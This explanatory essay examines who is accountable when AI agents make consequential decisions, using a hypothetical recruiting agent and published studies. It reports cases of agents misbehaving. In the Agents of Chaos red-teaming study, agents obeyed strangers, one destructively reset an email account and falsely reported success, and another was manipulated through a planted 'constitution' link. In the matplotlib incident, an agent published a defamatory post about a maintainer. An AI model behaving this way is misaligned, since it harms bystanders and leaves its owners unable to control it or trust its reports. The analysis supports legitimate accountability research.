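# Accountability for consequential decisions made by AI agents, and whether the gaps are inherent to their design

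## What accountability requires and who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions, using software tools and reacting to the results. Organisations now give agents work that ends in consequential decisions, meaning ones that materially affect someone's job, money, rights or access to services. When the outcome is bad, several companies and people have usually contributed to it, and it can be unclear which of them must answer for it. Some writers hold that this difficulty is inherent in machine autonomy. Others attribute it to how organisations set up, document and contract for agents, in which case those organisations could remove it.

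### One request to a recruiting agent

Suppose a recruiter at a manufacturing company types "Find the five best candidates for a maintenance engineer job and invite them to interview" into a hiring tool. This instruction leaves nearly everything open, including what "best" means and where to look.

The agent first turns the request into a plan to draft criteria, search a database of profiles, score the results and write to the top five candidates. Then it acts by querying the database, which returns 900 profiles. It "observes" this result only in the sense that the result becomes the input to its next step. Since 900 is too many to score, the agent revises the plan and adds a filter for people who have worked in the past twelve months. It repeats this loop until it has sent five invitations. The filter excludes a well-qualified engineer who spent fourteen months caring for a parent. The recruiter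 did not ask for the filter and may never learn that the agent added it.

This kind of improvisation is common. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, notes on its page *Trustworthy agents* that agents often meet situations their plan did not cover. An agent can resolve some of these by looking something up, but others depend on a preference that only the user can supply. The agent loses most of its usefulness if it stops every time, but may misread what the user wanted if it never does.

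Four parts carry out the loop. The model, here a language model, produces the plan and selects each next action. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that runs its steps, holds its memory and connects it to tools. Tools let the agent reach other systems, in this case a profile search and an email account. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or sessions, such as this recruiter's preference for candidates from small firms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists similar components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and counts the written instructions to the model as a separate component. Words like "choose" and "plan" describe computation here, without implying that the agent has or lacks a mind.

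LinkedIn sells a product close to the imagined one, called Hiring Assistant. According to Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*, a supervisor agent interprets the recruiter's request and calls on sub-agents to query an employer's applicant records, search for candidates or write outreach messages. ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025), a summary of LinkedIn's own engineering account, adds that the outreach component can send the messages, answer candidates' questions and schedule phone screens. LinkedIn's vice-president for engineering told Computer Weekly that the recruiter makes the final call, which may well be true for the candidates the recruiter sees. But LinkedIn also reported, in HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025), that early customers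 reviewed 62% fewer profiles. The company presents this as time saved, though it also raises the chance that no person opened a given candidate's profile.

A recruiting agent's authority is separate from its capability. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works, Zhao and Wei (2026) grade workflow authority in four levels: observe, recommend, prepare, and execute. They reserve the term "action-capable" for agents that can change an outside system or start consequential communication. The imagined agent sends invitations, so it operates at the execute level. Zhao and Wei distinguish this permission from authority over the final employment decision, and none of the works they coded establishes that an agent can safely hold authority over that decision.

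The software around the model can also change which candidates are found. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), a web agent running on a strong GPT-class model returned five people for a vague request. The paper's own system, designed to work out the requirements behind such a request, found 46, and nobody appeared on both lists. The test compared whole systems, and the builders of the second system also built the benchmark, so the claim that it is better deserves some caution. Still, which people an employer is shown as the best candidates evidently depends on the product it bought.

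### Who controls what, and who can see it

An AI agent's decision involves five parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds a product on that model and sells it. The deployer, here the manufacturing company, uses the product in its own decisions. The user, here the recruiter, gives the agent its task or reviews its output. The affected person, here the engineer, bears the outcome without having chosen the system.

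| Party | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and general behaviour of the model | The vacancy, the employer, the use that the product makes of an output |
| Vendor | Scaffold, available tools, default settings, what the product records | The employer's real needs, and why the model produced a given output |
| Deployer | Whether to use the agent, its permissions, who checks its work | The inside of the model and often much of the product |
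| User | The wording of the request and any approval step | Searches and filters that the product does not display |
| Affected person | The contents of a profile or application | Which criterion counted, or that an agent took part |

Real products depart from these typical positions. LinkedIn fine-tunes models on its own data about skills and job changes, which makes it partly a developer as well as a vendor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents the variation across 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with the companies. It finds that OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold for its ChatGPT Agent and can see the context in which people use it. HubSpot's Breeze, by contrast, lets businesses assemble their own agents on a model from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run an agent,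 and the customer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

The affected person has the weakest position. A candidate who does not know that an agent ran the search has little reason to ask about its filters. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and business platforms generally left disclosure to the customer. They read documents and did not test the agents, so some products may disclose more than their makers document.

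IMDA traces a similar chain from model developers through system and tool providers to deployers and end users. This simplified chain omits the person affected by a decision. Under the framework, the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, "remain accountable". Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that IMDA updated this official guidance in May 2026. The guidance sets out who should be accountable but leaves open whether deployers can meet that responsibility. IMDA concedes that doing so is hard when an agent's actions emerge from interactions instead of fixed logic.

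### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In everyday use, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. The most useful narrow definition comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about European Union institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

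In the engineer's case, the actor might be the employer and the forum a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The employer first has to tell the forum what the agent did and why the company let it work that way. The forum then questions the account, for example by asking whether the filter was relevant to the job and whether anyone checked. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the employer may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if none are imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

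This definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which people often mistake for it. An employer that publishes a description of its hiring tool is being transparent, but it has not explained itself to anyone in particular, and no one is obliged to examine the description. A setting that stops the agent from sending email without approval controls behaviour in advance, while having to explain to a court why the setting was off is accountability. Bovens treats accountability as one of many forms of control and as inherently retrospective, though people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently beforehand.

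Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise for what happened. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it may exist without moral fault. Accountability, moral responsibility and liability do not always occur together. A company may owe damages for a filter that nobody there knew about. A recruiter who noticed such a filter and did nothing may deserve blame without being legally liable. A head of personnel may be accountable to the board, and have to explain what happened, while being neither blameworthy nor personally liable.

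Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that an AI agent cannot itself be the accountable actor. Answering to a forum is a role, like that of company director, which institutions confer on those they expect to justify their conduct and bear consequences. AI systems lack the capacities that the role presupposes. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by examining the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers in the Kantian tradition mean the capacity to give oneself moral law, which on their view no current AI system has. Confusing the two senses makes "the system acted autonomously" sound like an explanation and obscures the human choices of objectives, permissions and deployment.

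Medsker and Virmani are right that such choices lie behind every action of an agent. But it does not follow that any of the people who made those choices had enough control over a particular outcome, or enough warning of it, to be fairly held accountable for it. The dispute about responsibility gaps is largely about whether any of them did.

### Four requirements

Bovens's account implies that accountability requires evidence of what happened and somebody who can be made to bear consequences. Without evidence, an actor cannot explain what it did and a forum cannot question it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites a similar formulation by the political scientist Johan Olsen, in which accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and having the capability to sanction.

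Control and foresight matter when a forum passes judgement. It can judge somebody who had neither, but the judgement will be unfair. Bovens discusses this problem in large organisations, where many people each contribute a part. A forum can hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, or pick any member to answer for the whole. Both approaches are simple, but they raise moral objections once sanctions are involved, because the penalty may be out of proportion to what the person did. Judging individuals by their actual contribution is fairer but much harder. A forum can also proceed against the organisation as a body, without looking for an individual. So an employer may be able to answer for the engineer's exclusion even if none of its employees could fairly do so alone.

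Control means having the power to prevent or change this kind of outcome. In the engineer's case, the vendor could have made the product display every filter, and the employer could have required a review before any invitation went out. A manager who "owns" the hiring tool in title but cannot change its settings has no control in this sense.

Foresight concerns the kind of outcome, not its details. Nobody could have predicted that a twelve-month filter would remove this engineer on this day, but any experienced recruiter could have expected that an automated search might count a career break against someone. Whether an outcome was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. It is always foreseeable that the agent will get something wrong, and the exact sequence of steps almost never is, so people who disagree about foresight are often disagreeing about which description to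 use.

The central piece of evidence is the trace, the stored record of an agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. If the hiring tool keeps only the final five names, there is no record of the filter, and the employer could not explain the exclusion even if it wanted to. Consequences require an identifiable person or organisation that is within a forum's reach and has something to lose, which the agent does not.

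A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being fairly held responsible. It differs from a failure of proof, in which somebody met those conditions but the records that would show it are missing.

### What "inherent" could mean

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create accountability gaps by their nature. Whether AI agents do too depends on what "inherent" means. On the strongest reading, the gap arises for any system that plans and acts. The agent selected the twelve-month filter, so on this reading no person did, and no log or contract can change that afterwards.

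A more modest claim is that the gap arises only above some level of autonomy or in some arrangements, such as when agents pass work to other agents faster than anyone can follow. On this view, a recruiter who approves each search would be answerable in the ordinary way, but nobody would be if the agent ran overnight on a trigger.

The gap may instead come from choices about what the agent may do, what the product records, who has to check the agent's work, and what the contract provides. These choices can change while the model stays the same, so the gap would be a result of how agents are commonly deployed, and inherent only in a loose sense.

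People largely determine how autonomous an AI agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Staufer and colleagues apply that scale and find that a single product can span most of it, from ordinary chat at the low end to unattended research at the high end. IMDA likewise ties an agent's range of actions to its tools, and its autonomy to its instructions and the degree of human involvement. These findings are evidence against treating autonomy as a fixed property of a model. They do not refute the threshold claim, however, because if a gap opens whenever nobody is watching, it opens regardless of who made that decision.

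Nguyen and colleagues appear to defend the strongest reading. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derive 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability cannot be achieved "regardless of effort". They mean effort within an unchanged configuration of people, systems and institutions. They place the conditions on a continuum. A clear allocation of roles would solve the problems at one end, while those in the middle need new rules or incentives. Accountability is conceptually out of reach only at the far end, where their example is an AI system that would have to experience punishment or remorse. The agent's inability to answer for a decision is a good reason to stop looking to the agent for accountability, but it does not show that the vendor, the employer and the recruiter all fail the four requirements too.

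To help tell the three meanings apart, one can keep the model fixed, change the deployment, and see whether the gap closes. HubSpot's Breeze shows that deployments can differ in this way in practice. Its agents' actions require approval by default, but an agent started by an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval. In the engineer's case, the employer could keep the same model but have the tool show the recruiter each filter before it runs, store the search, and put a named employee with authority over the settings in charge of the criteria. If the four requirements are then met, the original gap came from the deployment. If they are still not met under any arrangement anyone can devise, the case for an inherent gap is stronger, although someone might still find an arrangement that works.

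The changed deployment must still contain an agent, since having a recruiter search by hand closes the gap trivially. It must also be practical. Requiring approval at every step may restore control but remove the reason for using an agent, and a gap that can be closed only in ways no employer will accept is likely to stay open. Compensation alone is not enough either. A rule that makes the employer compensate the engineer, whatever anyone knew or could have done, would supply a consequence. But Nguyen and colleagues list liability regardless of fault among the ways to relocate or contain a problem that governance cannot remove. If no person had control or foresight, the responsibility gap would remain even after the engineer was compensated.

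## How planning over many steps divides one decision among many people

People struggled to assign responsibility for decisions with many contributors long before AI. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". He argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Even a forum that knows exactly what each official did may find that every part was too small, or too innocent taken alone, to justify blame for the whole.

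In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for software, alongside bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. All four also arise with AI agents, though some now take a different form.

When companies supply one another, each can use the many hands problem as an excuse. A machine learning engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that an AI developer could blame someone else's component, much as an aircraft maker might blame a supplier. Developers can also blame bugs, because people tend to regard software errors as a normal risk of making software and nobody's fault in particular. With agents, it can be harder to say whether there was a bug at all. A bug is a departure from what a program should do, and in the case of the rejected maintenance engineer, nobody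 had specified whether the agent should filter on recent employment.

When people blame the computer, they now often blame "the agent". *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's summary of this habit: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Porter (2025) reports a consensus that AI systems cannot yet bear responsibility, so blaming the agent holds nobody responsible.

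Ownership without liability means that a company keeps the rights to software and the profits from it while disclaiming responsibility for the harm the software does. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service for AI tools and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did on its own. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for the developers of models.

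### What a multi-step run adds

A single-step classifier takes one application and returns one result, such as a suitability score. Like an agent's decision, that score depends on many people, including those who collected the data, trained the model, set the pass mark and decided to rely on it. But they all contributed before the applicant arrived. With an agent, people also contribute while the decision is being made.

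Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, contrasts ordinary software, which programmers give both a goal and a method, with agents, which people often give only a goal. The recruiter asked for the five best candidates, and the agent added "recently employed" as a sub-goal that nobody wrote. The recruiter therefore loses some control over the criteria, and the vendor cannot list in advance all the criteria that its product might generate. A classifier's learned criteria may be just as obscure, but people set the question it answers, and an employer can test it on thousands of past applications before relying on it. Testing an agent in the same way covers only the sub-goals that happen to come up.

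The agent also chooses which tools and data to use while it runs. An employer that connects an agent to a profile database, a browser and an email account approves the connections without knowing how the agent will use them. The makers of those tools contribute to hiring decisions they know nothing about. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses "skills", add-on capabilities that outside authors write for agents. An agent may break a regulation by combining skills that each passed a safety review. In hiring, one skill might read graduation years to check qualifications, and another might rank people by how long they are likely to stay. Together they could rank candidates by age, even though a reviewer would have had no reason to object to either skill alone.

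Here the employer has less control, and the toolmakers can foresee less. A classifier usually has fixed inputs, so a reviewer can examine the combination that will actually run. It is less clear how much harm comes from combinations. Hu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of the popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, fail a security review. They count this as a failure of the whole system, but it looks more like a failure of individual skills, which the marketplace could catch by reviewing each one.

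Memory lets an early error outlast the run that produced it. Suppose the recruiter rejects an unemployed candidate for an unrelated reason, and the agent stores the note "prefers people currently employed". Months later, a colleague searches for candidates for a different job, and the note shapes the results. The colleague made a sound request and had no warning. A trace of the later run might contain the note but not its source, so evidence suffers as well as control and foresight. A classifier with fixed weights carries nothing over from one applicant to the next. It may contain an old error from its training data, but that error affects every similar applicant until someone retrains the model, so it is easier to find by comparing outcomes.

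Some agents start other agents. A supervisor agent that delegates a search restates the task in its own words, and a detail of the recruiter's request can be lost. LinkedIn's engineers designed the sub-agents in Hiring Assistant, so the company can test each hand-off. A vendor can foresee much less if an agent creates its helpers during the run, with instructions that no person has read, and the deployer may not know how many processes are acting on its behalf. A classifier cannot create helpers, and when engineers connect several classifiers, they set the sequence beforehand.

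Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of growth "recursive diffusion", a term that also covers models trained on other models' output, and argue that the chain can lengthen faster than anyone can trace it. They had fairly little material on it. They coded 11 passages about it in the literature and 4 in their interviews with professionals, compared with 24 in each for diffusion between organisations, as in ordinary supply chains. These counts measure how much material they had, not how often the problem occurs.

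People and agents also adjust to each other. If the recruiter accepts a shortlist, the agent may treat the criteria behind it as correct and look for more candidates of the same kind. The recruiter then sees only those candidates and comes to think of them as the normal field. The recruiter approves every step but has less control than the approvals suggest, because earlier steps have already narrowed the options. This also happens with classifiers, but more slowly. Applicants learn which words raise a score, and a company that retrains a model on its own past selections reinforces the model's preference for those words. An agent can go through several rounds of adjustment in one conversation.

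### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed several of these mechanisms in a live setting. They built their agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, scheduled tasks and messaging. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and shared servers on the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

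Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, the person with administrative control over it, but other people could also write to it. Shapira and colleagues report eleven cases of failure and several in which the agents resisted an attack.

In Case Study 1, a researcher called Natalie emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash disclosed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its set-up was incomplete. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved this, and did so again when Ash asked for confirmation. The reset wiped Ash's local mail set-up, which Chris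 had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported success, but the reset had not deleted the email, which Chris could still see on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether Natalie, Ash, Chris, the makers of OpenClaw or the developer of the model was at fault, and leave the question open. They also write that agents in such settings can cause outcomes for which no single person can reasonably claim responsibility. Case Study 1 is a weak example of such an outcome. Natalie had no authority over the account, but she knew what the reset was and could have stopped it at two points. Chris's responsibility is less clear, because Chris could have restricted Ash beforehand but was not told about the request. The case is better evidence that a missing tool can turn a small request into a destructive one, and that a false report of success can mislead whoever relies on it next.

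In other cases, an agent's memory or its exchanges with others shaped what it did. One outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could keep editing. The agent later shared the link with another agent without being asked, which extended the outsider's influence to an agent the outsider had not approached. In another case, Ash had published researchers' names without consent. A researcher rejected every remedy Ash offered, and the offers grew from removing names to deleting memories and finally to leaving the server. Interaction can also correct errors. An agent called Doug refused a suspicious request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. After they exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned of manipulation and Mira adopted the more cautious policy.

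Shapira and colleagues conclude that today's agents lack three foundations of accountability. The first is a stakeholder model, a representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions affect and what it owes to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully. When an outsider asked, one agent, Ash, provided a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. The second is verifiable identity, which the agents lacked because a display name on Discord does not prove who is writing. The third is reliable authentication, a way to confirm that an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it.

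These deficits mainly affect the owner's control. An owner may formally have sole authority, but this means little if the agent also obeys strangers. Shapira and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, so it can mistake an email written to look like an order from the owner for a real one. They regard this as a structural feature that better engineering of the same design will not remove. The deployment as a whole need not share this limit, because the software around the model can check a login before it lets a destructive command run, however the model has interpreted the email.

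The experiment was designed to find single counterexamples, so it does not measure failure rates. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and OpenClaw was an early product with many faults. The agents were also less independent than "autonomous" suggests. People initiated most of their actions, and the agents readily asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

### The matplotlib incident

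In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent operating outside any laboratory submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, under the account name MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

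Shambaugh's first account appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He wrote that whoever deployed the agent was responsible for it in theory, but in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. No company operated the agent, and a person could set up such an agent without giving a name.

The operator came forward anonymously, after six days according to Shambaugh and over a week according to Nguyen and colleagues. In a statement reproduced in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to blog frequently and, when it reported comments on its work, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication,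 and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that the agent was operating autonomously. After *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the case, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The public can see the agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub but has no log of the operator's messages.

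If the operator's account is broadly true, the contributions came from several places:

| Contribution | Source | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the attack, with its invented details | A language model; the operator had switched between several | The model's developer, through training |
| An instruction to update its own personality file | OpenClaw's default file | OpenClaw's makers or the operator |
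| An opening line that encouraged a persona | OpenClaw's default "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", later altered to describe a "scientific programming God" | OpenClaw's makers or the operator |
| The line "Don't stand down" | Unknown: the operator could not say when it entered the file | The operator, by checking the file |
| A public blog and no review before posting | The operator | The operator |

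The model wrote the attack, but the defaults and the operator's choices gave it a combative role and a place to publish. No company could see the whole arrangement, because the operator used models from several providers. Knowledge of what the agent was doing was therefore spread among more parties than control over it. The operator could have read the personality file, required approval for posts or stopped the agent, and could have foreseen that an agent with these instructions might insult someone in public, even if nobody could have predicted this particular post.

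The incident is poor evidence for a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because one person probably had enough control and foresight to answer for the outcome. But the evidence was inadequate, and consequences were hard to impose. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator apologised, but it is hard to question or sue an anonymous person. Nguyen and colleagues describe an unusual reversal in which the agent was the only visible actor and the human behind it was absent. An employer that uses a recruiting agent is much easier to find, though hidden changes to the agent's instructions and unreviewed messages could cause problems there too.

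### Whether responsibility drains away

A 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", in which, according to SmarterArticles, moral responsibility drains away across the steps of an agentic workflow. This is a stronger claim than that responsibility becomes hard to trace. Giessler (2026) presents a similar idea, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's "responsibility evaporation". When an agent causes harm, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour, so each is responsible to some extent but none is responsible enough.

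In the engineer's case, the recruiter could say that the request never mentioned career breaks, the employer that it only bought the product, and the vendor that it never programmed the filter. All three statements may be true, but they concern only each party's link to the exact act. A penalty for career breaks was a foreseeable kind of outcome, and if the parties are judged on that basis, much of the responsibility that seemed to have disappeared can still be assigned to them.

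The image of draining also suggests that each contribution gets smaller as the number of steps grows. Hu and colleagues offer a definition that helps to test this. They measure a party's causal contribution to a harm as

contribution = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm in the same run without that party's relevant decisions).

Suppose the engineer had a 90% chance of exclusion in the actual run. If the vendor had made the product display its filters, the recruiter would probably have removed this one, and the chance would have fallen to 20%. A review by the employer would have had the same effect. The vendor and the employer each contributed 0.7, the difference between the two probabilities. Their contributions add up to more than one because either party could have prevented most of the risk. Adding steps to the workflow does not by itself reduce either contribution.

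Hu and colleagues assign responsibility in proportion to causal contribution, counting only harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen. They require all the shares, including one for institutions, to add up to one. Shares therefore tend to shrink as the number of contributors grows, but this is a result of the rule for dividing responsibility and not of any change in the causal facts. A fixed total makes sense for dividing compensation, but less obviously for moral responsibility, since two people who could each have prevented a harm may both be fully to blame for it.

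The cascade is a real danger when either of two tools would be enough to produce the same result. Suppose a search tool from one supplier filters out career breaks, and a ranking tool from another would have placed the engineer last anyway. Removing either tool leaves the chance of exclusion at 90%, so the same measure puts each supplier's contribution at zero, and each can truthfully say that its product made no difference. This is a familiar weakness of tests based on what would have happened otherwise, and it has more opportunities to arise in long workflows with overlapping checks. A forum would have to consider the two tools together, or turn to the employer that combined them.

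Other papers more directly reject the idea that responsibility is diffused. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that decision-making is spread throughout the system but treats the agent as a clear focal point that represents the intent of its author or designer. It holds the end user finally responsible for using the service at all. This approach works best where one company designed the agent. It is less helpful for MJ Rathbun, whose instructions came partly from OpenClaw, partly from the operator and perhaps partly from the agent's own edits. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* instead attributes ethical failures to human design choices and arrangements for accountability, while granting that opacity and limited control complicate this attribution. The operator's choices in the matplotlib incident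 fit that account well.

The hardest case for the formula is a harmful combination that no contributor could reasonably have foreseen. Hu and colleagues assign the remaining responsibility to institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for instance through certification or monitoring, but failed to. In the example of the two skills that together rank candidates by age, that institution might be the marketplace that distributed them or a regulator. If no institution had that capacity either, the formula leaves the remaining responsibility assigned to nobody, and the responsibility gap persists.

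## Permissions, identity and records: tracing an outcome to a person

Dividing responsibility for the engineer's exclusion requires knowing what happened. Suppose the engineer learns six months later that an agent ran the search, and asks why no invitation came. The profile database may show that somebody searched it one morning with a twelve-month filter. The employer must still establish which agent sent that query, who authorised the agent to search, why it added the filter, and whether the filter caused the exclusion. Each answer requires a record that somebody had to set up before the search ran.

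### Which agent, and on whose authority

An agent identifier ties an action to a particular agent. It has to lead to the running copy, the version of its model and scaffold, and the organisation that deployed it. A product name is not enough, because two recruiters may run the same product on the same day with different settings. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

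An employer can easily end up without a separate identifier for each agent. It may give an agent the recruiter's password, or run all its agents through a shared account. The database then records a login that a recruiter, a recruiting agent or an unrelated agent could have used, and studying the model later will not reveal which one did. An identifier must also be linked to a person. The agent in the matplotlib incident had a stable account name, but the name didn't identify anyone.

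Authenticated delegation supplies that connection: a person issues the agent a limited authority that other systems can check. Tobin South and colleagues describe a version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which builds on the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. For the recruiter it might work like this:

1. The recruiter signs in to the employer's authorisation service, which confirms the recruiter's identity.
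2. The service issues a token, a small digitally signed file. The token names the recruiter and the agent, lists what the agent may do (search profiles for one vacancy and send up to five invitations), and expires on Friday.
3. The agent attaches the token to each request. The database checks the signature, refuses anything outside the limits, and stores the token's number beside the query.
4. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives a token with the same or narrower limits that refers back to the original.

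Changing one character of the token invalidates the signature, so the agent cannot widen its own authority, however it interprets its instructions. It can still misuse the authority it has. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* used their owners' permissions on behalf of strangers, and a valid token would not have stopped any action it allowed.

The token proves that the recruiter let the agent search, but not that the recruiter wanted the filter, because permission to search profiles covers any filter. The employer could restrict the agent to filters that its personnel department had approved. A person would then have chosen the available criteria, but the agent would be less able to adapt a search to the job.

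### What a useful trace holds

Once the employer knows which agent ran and for whom, it needs the trace of what the agent did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and tried to keep everything a developer would want when debugging. For each run, they stored the task, the system's design, and the prompts and tools given to each component. For each step, they stored which component acted, the complete input it received, its output, and the raw record of any tool call.

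The inputs are important for accountability. A log of outputs would record that the agent added a twelve-month filter, but an investigator would need the inputs to tell whether the filter came from a line in the vendor's instructions, a preference stored from another recruiter's search, or nothing in particular, each of which points to a different party.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing parts affect an investigator's accuracy. An AI investigator given the full records and the correct answer to the original task identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about the system, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%.

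In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) ran a more controlled test, keeping the runs the same and changing only the record of them. In their artificial workflows, agents had to update a particular ticket, document or order. Zhu and Pu planted a wrong reference at an early step. A later step followed it and changed the wrong item, and a final check detected the mismatch. Five language models then read the records and tried to find where the fault began.

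With complete records, the models found the step where the failure began in 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) of cases. Zhu and Pu then cut the records down to fields that fit OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two widely used conventions for software logs. The models still detected almost every failure, but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always picked the step where the damage became visible.

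The most important field was the content of the decision, meaning what a component selected. When Zhu and Pu removed it, no model ever found the origin. This was expected, because they had designed pairs of runs that look identical without that field. But the same thing would happen with a hiring log that records "search completed" and not the filter used. Adding the actors' names and roles to a pared-down record raised accuracy by 38 to 94 percentage points. But four of the five models did as well or better without the data on tool inputs and state changes, which may have drawn their attention to later events.

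These figures probably make standard logs look worse than they are, because the reduced formats were Zhu and Pu's own conservative versions and engineers can add fields to either convention. They also certainly overstate how useful complete logs are. On 218 natural failures from the collection by Chen and colleagues, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the full record, and in none with the content removed.

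### Finding the step that caused the harm

Researchers call this task "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known test, the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. The systems were answering questions that required web searches, files or calculation. Logs from automatically assembled teams had at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One, a carefully engineered general-purpose system, had up to 130.

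Zhang and colleagues call a step in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, they treat the earliest as the cause. The "responsible agent" is the software component that took that step. Identifying this component does not establish which company or person must answer for it.

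Three experts labelled the runs and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automated method for identifying the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the right step succeeded in 14.2%. On the longest logs, accuracy for steps fell to nearly zero.

Results from 2026 are much better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) kept the older GPT-4o model but had it trace how information passed from step to step, choose up to four possible causes, and judge whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models for the cause.

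| Method on Who&When | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods in each column | 52.7% | 20.4% | 54.3% | 7.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
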